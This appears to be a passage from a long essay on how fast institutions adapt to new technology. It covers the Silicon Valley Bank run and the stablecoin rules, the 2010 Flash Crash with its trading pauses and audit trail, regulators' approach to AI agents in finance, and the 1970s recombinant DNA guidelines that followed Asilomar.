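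The American Action Forum says Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days. Depending on which figure is right, SVB lost deposits 25 to 35 times as fast. The gap is wider relative to each bank's size, since Washington Mutual lost about a tenth of its deposits in the whole run and SVB lost about a quarter in one day. With the withdrawals expected on Friday, SVB would have lost roughly 85 per cent of its deposits.

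Large depositors could move quickly long before smartphones and social media. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that relied on big uninsured deposits, lost roughly 30 per cent of its funding in about ten days in May 1984. SVB's run was fast partly because its customers knew one another and had far more reason to run than Washington Mutual's, many of whom were insured. Technology probably explains much of why SVB's run took one day when Continental's took about ten.

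The run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was faster than the rules assumed. The liquidity coverage ratio, introduced after 2008, requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. For most uninsured business deposits, it assumes that 25 to 40 per cent will be withdrawn in that time. SVB was exempt, and the Federal Reserve calculates that it would have missed the full standard by about 9 per cent in December 2022. Meeting the standard would have made the bank more resilient, but not enough to pay out 85 per cent of its deposits in two days.

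### Sixteen months of supervision

Supervisors had known about many of the weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six formal findings about how the bank planned for withdrawals, and judged the faults fundamental. But another team had rated the bank satisfactory that July, and staff wondered whether it was reasonable to change the rating so soon. The first downgrade came in August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to repairs, but the bank failed before they delivered it. It then had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The deciding stage had lasted sixteen months, from the November 2021 findings to the collapse, without producing a binding response.

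The rules also had built-in delays. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks faced stricter standards, and the Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. In its review, the Fed estimates that this postponed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. SVB crossed the threshold in 2021 but got a long transition period, so its first official stress test would have come in 2024.

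Some of the measures also suited an older kind of bank. Supervisors of smaller banks commonly looked at "core deposits" as a share of assets, which excludes large fixed-term deposits and money raised through brokers, traditionally the first funds to be withdrawn. SVB's very large checking accounts counted as core, so its funding appeared stable. The Federal Reserve admits that its monitoring of emerging risks did not explicitly consider how depositors' behaviour was changing.

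Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken over bank supervision only in 2022, so he had some interest in blaming his predecessor's lighter approach. The review concedes that the causes of a single failure are hard to separate, and the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* list mismanagement by the bank's board first. The American Action Forum doubted that tougher rules would prevent similar mismanagement. But Congress's auditors also found that regulators had not stepped up their actions in time (GAO, 2023).

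Faster supervisors could not have done much on 9 March 2023. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it lacked the arrangements to borrow quickly. Supervisors needed to act during the preceding year and a half, when the problem did not require a response within hours.

On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed every deposit, whatever its size, at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023) reports that Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC's chairman, later told senators that this decision had implications for the entire system. As with the money funds in 2008, large uninsured customers now have some reason to expect a rescue they have not paid for.

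### Stablecoins and a new ban on interest

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, was one of SVB's depositors. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually $1, and backs with reserves such as bank deposits and Treasury bills. It is much like a share in a money fund. Circle had $3.3 billion of its reserves at SVB, and on 11 March 2023 USDC fell below 90 cents. It recovered once the government guaranteed the deposits.

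In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins. It bars issuers from paying holders any interest or yield "in connection with the holding, use or retention" of the coins, in the wording of a proposed rule summarised in A&O Shearman's *OCC issues proposed rules to implement the GENIUS Act*. Banks worried about losing deposits to stablecoins, as Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) explains, and the ban is meant to stop stablecoins from outbidding them, much as Regulation Q had stopped banks from outbidding one another. Banks have been free to pay interest on checking accounts since July 2011.

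Both bans are weak because each applies to only one kind of firm. Suppose $1,000 of stablecoins is backed by Treasury bills that earn $40 a year. The issuer may not pay any of the $40 to the holder. But it can share the money with the exchange where the holder keeps the coins, and the Act did not expressly stop the exchange from paying the holder a "reward". This alternative existed before the law took effect, whereas savers in the 1970s had to wait for someone to invent the money fund.

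The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, tried to close the gap in February 2026. It proposed to presume that an issuer was breaking the law if it had an arrangement with a related firm that paid interest to holders, unless the issuer could show otherwise. According to Manatt's *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act*, the OCC had in mind Circle's revenue-sharing with the exchange Coinbase and a similar arrangement between the issuer Paxos and PayPal. The proposal also let an issuer take up to seven days to redeem coins if holders tried to cash in more than 10 per cent of them in a day. That looks risky after March 2020, since holders who see redemptions nearing 10 per cent have a reason to cash in before the delay applies.

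The OCC's final rule, issued in October 2026, dropped the presumption. Exchanges may not pay customers simply for holding or using stablecoins, but they may reward other activities, which the OCC will judge case by case. One likely example is lending coins to a pool that other people trade against. The American Bankers Association complained that this preserves the status quo, and the Blockchain Association, which represents crypto firms, thanked the OCC for listening. The burden of proof no longer falls on the issuer, so much depends on how closely the OCC examines each scheme.

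Each side in this dispute can cite the 1970s. Steele (2026), in *The CLARITY Act poses a threat to the structure of the banking system*, warns that some proposals before Congress could restructure American finance in disruptive ways, and money funds did show how quickly savers will move for a better rate. Malekan (2026), in *The banking lobby's bad faith campaign to kill the Clarity Act*, considers the banks' position anti-consumer, and Regulation Q did cost small savers the most, because they could not afford a Treasury bill. But the main danger from money funds in 2008 was their uninsured promise of $1 a share. A ban on interest does not address that danger, so the Act's rules on reserves and redemption matter more.

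The Clarity Act, a broader crypto bill that the House had passed, would have required regulators to define which rewards are allowed. It would also have let them ban payments they had previously permitted, without waiting for a new law, if banks with less than $10 billion in assets lost enough deposits to suffer substantial harm. The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026). Its current text lapses on 3 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026). The GENIUS Act and the OCC's rule both take effect fifteen days later, according to the dates in *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

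## Market supervision after the 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share indexes, already down that day, fell by another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation of this "Flash Crash". The SEC, which oversees share trading, approved automatic pauses for single stocks within five weeks of the crash. It also proposed a database of every order in the stock and options markets, but the exchanges did not finish it until 2024.

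### Rules for a trading floor

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, brokers traded shares face to face on an exchange floor. Congress made each exchange police its own members under the SEC's supervision, which suited a market where most trading in a company's shares took place in one building. On the New York Stock Exchange, one firm, the specialist, managed the orders in each stock and had a duty to help keep trading orderly. An official who wanted to know what had happened in a stock could start by asking its specialist.

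The SEC also sent brokers questionnaires, known as "blue sheets" after the colour of the paper, asking who had bought and sold. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), an electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s as trading grew. After enforcement cases in 1996 and 2000, the dealers' association and several options exchanges had to build records of the orders on their own markets.

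Trading then moved to computers, and in 2005 the SEC adopted rules that pushed exchanges to compete for each order. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its listed shares fell from 79 per cent in January 2005 to 25 per cent in October 2009. The average time to fill a small order fell from about ten seconds to less than one. A broker could now split an order among a dozen venues. To follow that order, an official had to combine records that used different formats and often shared no order number, a process the SEC describes as slow and prone to error.

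### Half an hour on 6 May

Share prices were already falling that afternoon because investors feared a Greek default. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which has a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

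The joint report by SEC and CFTC staff treats this order as the trigger. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. If $V_{t-1}$ is the number of contracts traded in the last minute, the algorithm sells

$$q_t = 0.09\,V_{t-1}$$

Selling in proportion to recent volume works well if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then pass contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume doubles to 40,000 without any new long-term buyers, so the algorithm sells 3,600. The joint report describes this kind of feedback. The company had earlier taken more than five hours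 to sell a similar number of contracts, but this time it took about twenty minutes.

| Time | What happened, mostly from the joint report |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start to sell, and the E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
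| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| About 2:47 | The Dow Jones index is almost 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, below the previous day's close |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at reasonable prices |

Just before the pause, buyers' orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day, according to the joint report as quoted in *The Flash Crash*. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts had moved the price 12.75 points in about half a second. The price moved the last 6 of those points in five milliseconds, according to an account that the SEC published.

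Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms' systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving so much, and the remaining sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that dealers posted only because they had a duty to quote something. Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly traded at one cent. The New York exchange had also slowed trading in some stocks while other exchanges carried on, and Compliance Week lists this mismatch among the regulators' early lines of inquiry.

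After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. A sale at 55 per cent below the 2:40 price was not cancelled. The regulators published preliminary findings after twelve days and the joint report on 1 October, according to *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro* (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010).

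### Did the sell order cause the crash?

Nanex, a company that sells market data, disagreed with the joint report. It said the crash began at 2:42:44, when one or more fast market makers reached the limit of what they would hold and sold abruptly. NexusFi, a traders' website, repeats this account. The joint report's own figures give critics some support, because they show that the algorithm sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, when buyers were coming back and prices were mostly rising. But the algorithm may still have contributed to the crash, because it sold about 35,000 contracts before then, while buyers were disappearing.

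*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. These firms traded much as they did on other days, but they never held many contracts for long, so they could not absorb a sale as large as the one that day.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged another suspect, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London, and on 6 May his orders at times made up a fifth or more of all visible offers to sell E-minis. He pleaded guilty in 2016. But he had switched off his program at about 2:40, before the steepest fall. In 2017 the researchers Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. The most convincing explanation is still that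 a large, clumsily executed order set off the crash when traders were already nervous, and Sarao may have contributed.

The joint report does not mention Sarao, even though the one exchange that traded E-minis had all the orders. An outside trader who had worked alone on the data later led the CFTC to him. Scattered records explain much of the delay in reconstructing share trading, but not why officials missed Sarao.

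### Pauses for single stocks

After the crash of 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall. These applied to the whole market and did not trip on 6 May. The first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have stopped trading.

The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, met the heads of the exchanges on 10 May. The exchanges filed matching rules on 18 May, and the SEC approved them on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. The rules required every exchange to stop trading a share in the S&P 500 for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. CME Group (2010) later urged regulators to go further and require uniform price limits for shares and the futures based on them.

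The exchanges adopted these pauses almost four months before the joint report came out. They could act this early because a pause gives buyers time to return regardless of what started the fall, as CME's five-second pause had just suggested. The Collingridge dilemma matters less when a remedy can work before anyone fully understands the cause of the problem.

The first version of the trading-pause rule was crude. On 16 June 2010, mistaken trades briefly doubled the price of Washington Post shares and set off the first pause. In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing the rule with "limit up–limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in a stock if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015 the new system halted trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. The exchanges had to adjust it again, but investors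 had some protection while the rules were being revised.

### Fourteen years to build an audit trail

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, according to its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* page. Each broker and exchange reports its own part in handling an order, under its own order number. The system links these numbers into a chain with a single identifier, so an official can follow the order from the first broker to the final trade.

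| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | The SEC orders the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to write a joint plan |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the plan |
| January 2017 | The exchanges and FINRA choose a contractor, Thesys Technologies |
| November 2018 | They start reporting, a year late |
| Early 2019 | They drop Thesys and hire FINRA to build the system |
| June 2020 | Brokers start reporting |
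| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA declare the system complete |

Thesys, a trading-technology firm, had won the contract over FINRA, which already ran the largest existing record of orders. As the first deadline approached in November 2017, the exchanges asked for more time. The SEC refused, but the exchanges missed the deadline. They had faced little penalty for delay before 2019. That year the SEC proposed target dates for four milestones and a cut in the fees the exchanges could recover if they missed them, according to Markets Media's *SEC Proposes Transparency, Accountability to CAT*.

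In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main trade group for brokers, blames flawed governance and funding. Higher volume also explains much of the increase. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The original estimate comes to $3.82 per million records and the 2025 budget to about $1.61, if 2025 volume matched 2024's. Cheaper computing should have lowered the unit cost anyway, and the 2026 budget is $156 million, so there was evidently waste to cut. But trading had also changed enormously while the exchanges were building the system. The median number of daily options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March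 2025.

The original plan also required customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Critics objected to a government database of millions of people under no suspicion, and to the damage a hacker could do with it. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, defending people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". The SEC let the exchanges leave out Social Security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in 2025, and made these changes permanent in January 2026. Regulators therefore still use the electronic blue sheets to find out who was behind an order.

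### Who pays for it

Brokers and exchanges argued for years over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, but let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The Eleventh Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Atlanta, pointed out that the original plan had expected brokers and exchanges to share the costs. On 25 July 2025 it struck down the formula as arbitrary and capricious but left the audit trail in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court delayed its ruling's effect for 60 days so that the SEC could redo its economic analysis, as Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* explains.

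The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026. The American Securities Association, which represents smaller financial firms, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it within about a week. SIFMA asked to support their challenge in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system and fund it with money from Congress, in a plan that would cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data. SIFMA, Citadel and the exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe had all supported public funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), so the two sides agree that neither should pay. They may still pay indirectly, since the SEC recovers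 its budget through a fee on share sales. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

Even the complete audit trail would leave gaps in a reconstruction of 6 May 2010, because it does not include futures, where the crash started. The new proposal would also let most firms' clocks be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, ten times as long as the final 6-point drop in the E-mini took.

### Why the pauses came first

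| | Single-stock pauses | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | The exchanges, FINRA and the SEC | The same bodies, on a plan, a contractor and a funding formula that brokers could challenge in court |
| Who paid | Each exchange, for a small change to its own system | Exchanges and brokers, in disputed shares |
| What it required | A trigger in existing trading software | A new database, and new reporting systems at brokers across the country |
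| First useful version | S&P 500 shares only | Most of the market, since an order can pass through many firms |

The exchanges also had more to gain from the trading pauses than from the audit trail. The pauses were meant to prevent another afternoon of one-cent trades, which would have driven customers away, while the audit trail mainly helped officials investigate those customers. Rival exchanges had to manage the audit trail project jointly and expected brokers to pay much of the cost, so they had little reason to hurry or economise.

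The technical task was also much harder, and no arrangement would have produced the audit trail in five weeks. But the SEC took more than six years to get from a proposal to an approved plan, before any contractor started work. Negotiation caused that part of the delay, and the SEC could probably have shortened it by running the project itself, as it now proposes to do.

### AI agents in financial markets

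Financial firms are beginning to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and transactions with little human help. In a speech on 24 June 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said he expected agents to help manage trading and household finances. He said that "legislation will never keep up" and thought traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas. He wanted the FCA to work more closely with firms, use its powers over whole markets more often, and sometimes act before Parliament does.

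His example was "buy now, pay later" credit, which took about six years to come under FCA regulation. Before then, the FCA relied on general consumer law. In 2022, for instance, it used that law to get four lenders to change contract terms it considered potentially unfair. Relying on general law gives firms less warning of what the regulator will demand.

Rathi also said the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it collects a billion rows of data a day. Such agents might greatly shorten an investigation like the one in 2010. They would do less to stop a crash. A supervisor cannot act on an alert within five milliseconds, so somebody has to authorise an automatic pause beforehand.

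American bank regulators have been more cautious. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty or misused model. Banks were to test models before use, have independent experts challenge them, and compare their forecasts with results. For example, if a model predicts that 2 per cent of borrowers will default, the bank can later count how many did.

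On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers traditional statistical models and AI but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. The new guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

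There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. An agent that reads a complaint, drafts a reply and issues a refund produces no single forecast to check against results, and the trucking case showed the risk of officials applying a familiar method where it does not fit. But the boundary is awkward, because a machine-learning model that scores loan applications is covered while an agent that gathers the documents and acts on the score is not. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Nearly three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

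Extending the guidance to agents would not address a failure like the one in 2010. The guidance covers how models interact within one bank, including through shared data and assumptions. In 2010, the algorithm that sold E-minis and the computers that passed them back and forth belonged to different firms, and none of those firms could have found the danger by testing only its own system.

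## A fast response: recombinant DNA, 1973–1978

American biologists were working under safety rules for recombinant DNA about three years after the first experiments, before anyone was harmed and before any company sold a product made with it. This is probably the best-known case of the advance adaptation that Ogburn thought possible, and it counts against the view that institutions must always lag. But the federal rules applied only to federally funded research, and the danger may have been largely imaginary.

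### What the scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Talbot explains the method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main DNA. A scientist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, joins it to a piece of DNA from another organism, such as a frog, and puts it back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, both new cells get a copy. Paul Berg's group at Stanford reported the first joined molecules in 1972. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put recombinant plasmids into living bacteria.

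Researchers usually inserted the recombinant DNA into *Escherichia coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a gene added in a laboratory might spread. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks with hardly any data. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

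### From the letter to the guidelines

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Scientists at a research conference ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards |
| July 1974 | Berg's committee, which the Academy set up in response, publishes its letter |
| February 1975 | About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, meet at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast |
| December 1975 | An advisory committee agrees on draft guidelines |
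| June 1976 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issues them |
| December 1978 | NIH issues a revision that generally requires less containment |
| 1979–1982 | NIH publishes further changes about every three months |

Berg and his colleagues had also asked NIH to set up the advisory committee, which first met the day after Asilomar ended. The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards and that a few should wait. NIH's guidelines replaced their recommendations with stricter ones. The guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976, the day they were announced. They applied to NIH's own laboratories and its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 in all, according to NIH (1976).

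The deciding stage, from the letter to the guidelines, lasted 23 months. Scientists first observed the pause and then had the Asilomar recommendations to follow, so the worst of the feared experiments were always under some restraint.

### Matching containment to risk

The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment, meaning the precautions in the laboratory.

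| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |

Each experiment also needed a level of biological containment, which limited the microbe's ability to survive if it escaped. EK1 required a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For EK2, scientists weakened that strain, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They had to show that no more than about one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory's special conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals or other realistic settings.

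The two barriers multiply. If a culture holds $N$ cells, a share $p$ escapes from the laboratory and a share $s$ of those can survive outside, the expected number of survivors is

$$N \times p \times s$$

A litre of dense culture holds roughly $10^{12}$ cells. If, for illustration, physical containment let one cell in a million escape, a million cells would get out. If these were EK2 cells, the expected number of survivors would be 0.01. This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but it shows why a laboratory could use a weaker microbe to make up for weaker physical containment. For random pieces of human or monkey DNA, which might contain a hidden virus, the 1976 guidelines accepted either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

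Each university had to have a local biosafety committee to oversee the work, and NIH's advisory committee evaluated the crippled strains. NIH enforced the guidelines through its research grants, which an institution could lose if it ignored them. In 1981, NIH took away some of the grants of Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor who had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval.

### Changing the rules without Congress

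The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended starting with stricter protections and revising them as scientists learned more. This was a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because the people who have to follow the rules will support relaxing them if they prove too strict but will probably resist tightening them if they prove too lenient.

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH still took eighteen months to revise the guidelines. It published two drafts, mailed the second to more than 2,500 people and held public hearings. The revision lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some.

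NIH also added a procedure for further changes to the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting of the advisory committee. The committee voted on it, and an NIH official decided whether to adopt it. Changes did not require an act of Congress because the guidelines were conditions on grants. The advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. From 1978 it had 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment, and each local committee needed two members from outside the institution.

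Most of the later changes loosened the rules, so the case is weaker evidence that this procedure could have tightened them quickly against opposition. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, attributes the loosening to competitive pressure and says Asilomar succeeded in its rhetoric but failed in substance. Talbot, who worked for NIH, attributes it to evidence that scientists had overestimated the hazards. Scientists wanted fewer restrictions, but the evidence was good, since by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant bacteria and viruses without a demonstrated hazard.

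*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this safety record as proof that careful controls need not hold back science. The record is weaker evidence that the controls prevented harm, because scientists later did many of the same experiments with far less containment and nothing went wrong then either. The strict rules of 1976 were probably unnecessary for most of this work, though nobody could have known that at the time, and the field flourished despite them.

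### Why it was quick

Cernea Clark (2025) points out in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1975. Most of the American ones depended on federal grants, so NIH could bind them without a new law. Equipment for containing microbes already existed because hospitals and infectious-disease laboratories had long needed it. Containment works whether an escaped microbe would cause cancer, spread antibiotic resistance or do nothing, much as a pause in trading works whatever caused prices to fall.

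No company yet had a factory or a product to defend, but Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the Asilomar meeting, and most people there did not know about it. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks that if the application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

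The scientists who noticed the problem were also doing the experiments, which removed most of the delay seen in other reforms. They also had selfish reasons to act. Alex Capron, who attended the Asilomar conference, told Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that lawyers had warned the scientists that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if they did nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that self-governance is more likely in a small field with an obvious risk and a government that may intervene. It counts only six historical cases at all similar to AI development, so Asilomar is an unusual precedent.

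### Companies and the city of Cambridge

The original guidelines bound only NIH-supported research, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but they still did not bind private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. From January 1980 companies could voluntarily submit their plans to NIH. By 1983, 51 companies had registered biosafety committees, but no federal law required them to follow the guidelines.

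Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), filled the gap within its borders. In June 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned from a newspaper article that Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. He held the first hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later the city council voted 5–4 to pause P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the pause by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

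The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and unanimously recommended allowing the research with a few extra precautions. The council agreed, 9–0, on 7 February 1977.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The city banned any experiment that needed more than P3 physical containment with EK2 biological containment, which ruled out work on random human DNA. It adopted NIH's future amendments in advance, but a city committee had to approve any work for which NIH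 had lowered the containment level. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained to MIT that Cambridge forbade research NIH allowed.

### Why companies came to want local rules

Scheffler (2025) found in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that by 1979 Cambridge's city committee had too few members to operate and that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the city's recombinant DNA rules. The mistake was discovered in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. Biogen helped the city write new rules, which the council passed in 1981. The company accepted inspections and fees but refused annual permit reviews, because a single refusal could have closed a site on which it planned to spend millions.

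Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the city considered a ban, and the company gave up. It met similar opposition in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Companies and their lenders came to value rules that would not change suddenly. By 2024, about ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules.

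This did not happen everywhere. Companies in California tended to choose lenient towns, and even Biogen's co-founder Walter Gilbert did some crucial experiments in Britain to avoid delays in Cambridge, Massachusetts. But Boston's experience shows that an industry may accept binding rules even after it has money at stake, if it needs permits and loans and has suspicious neighbours.

### What Asilomar left out

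The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), objected that the participants at Asilomar discussed the technique's safety but excluded its possible abuses and the ethics of altering human genes. They did not discuss biological weapons, because a new treaty seemed to have dealt with them. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved.

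Critics also objected that scientists were judging their own field. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that doing so won them autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust. There is some support for this in Somerville, where one alderman asked how residents should feel about experiments that had frightened the experts only five years earlier.

A broader agenda would probably have taken longer. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, also at Asilomar, brought together about 300 people in February 2025, including artists, activists and Indigenous representatives, to discuss five themes. They produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the attendees. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these with the 1975 statement, in which scientists bound themselves to precautions that NIH could then turn into rules. The entreaties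 are mostly requests for other people to act. The difference is also partly due to preparation, since in 1975 NIH already had a committee waiting to take over the work.

### How far the model fits AI

Luis Campos, the historian who led the organisation of the anniversary meeting, told attendees that people remember Asilomar in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elite's attempt to avoid regulation. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) take the first view and call Asilomar a remarkable success, while accepting that the scientists greatly overstated the danger. But Imperiale told Michigan Public that so few people worked with recombinant DNA in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he found it hard to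 imagine such a meeting happening again, even for biology.

Cobb is more pessimistic about AI. He argues that people must debate a technology before it becomes commercial, and that large financial interests have already made it too late to do much to restrict AI. Boston's biotechnology rules suggest that this is too sweeping, but those rules largely followed existing federal guidelines, so they were easier for companies to accept than new limits would have been.

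The number of developers is less of an obstacle, since a few companies build the most capable AI models. Funding is a bigger difference, because AI companies raise most of their own money and no agency can respond to a broken voluntary safety commitment by withdrawing grants.

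## The EU AI Act, drafted before ChatGPT

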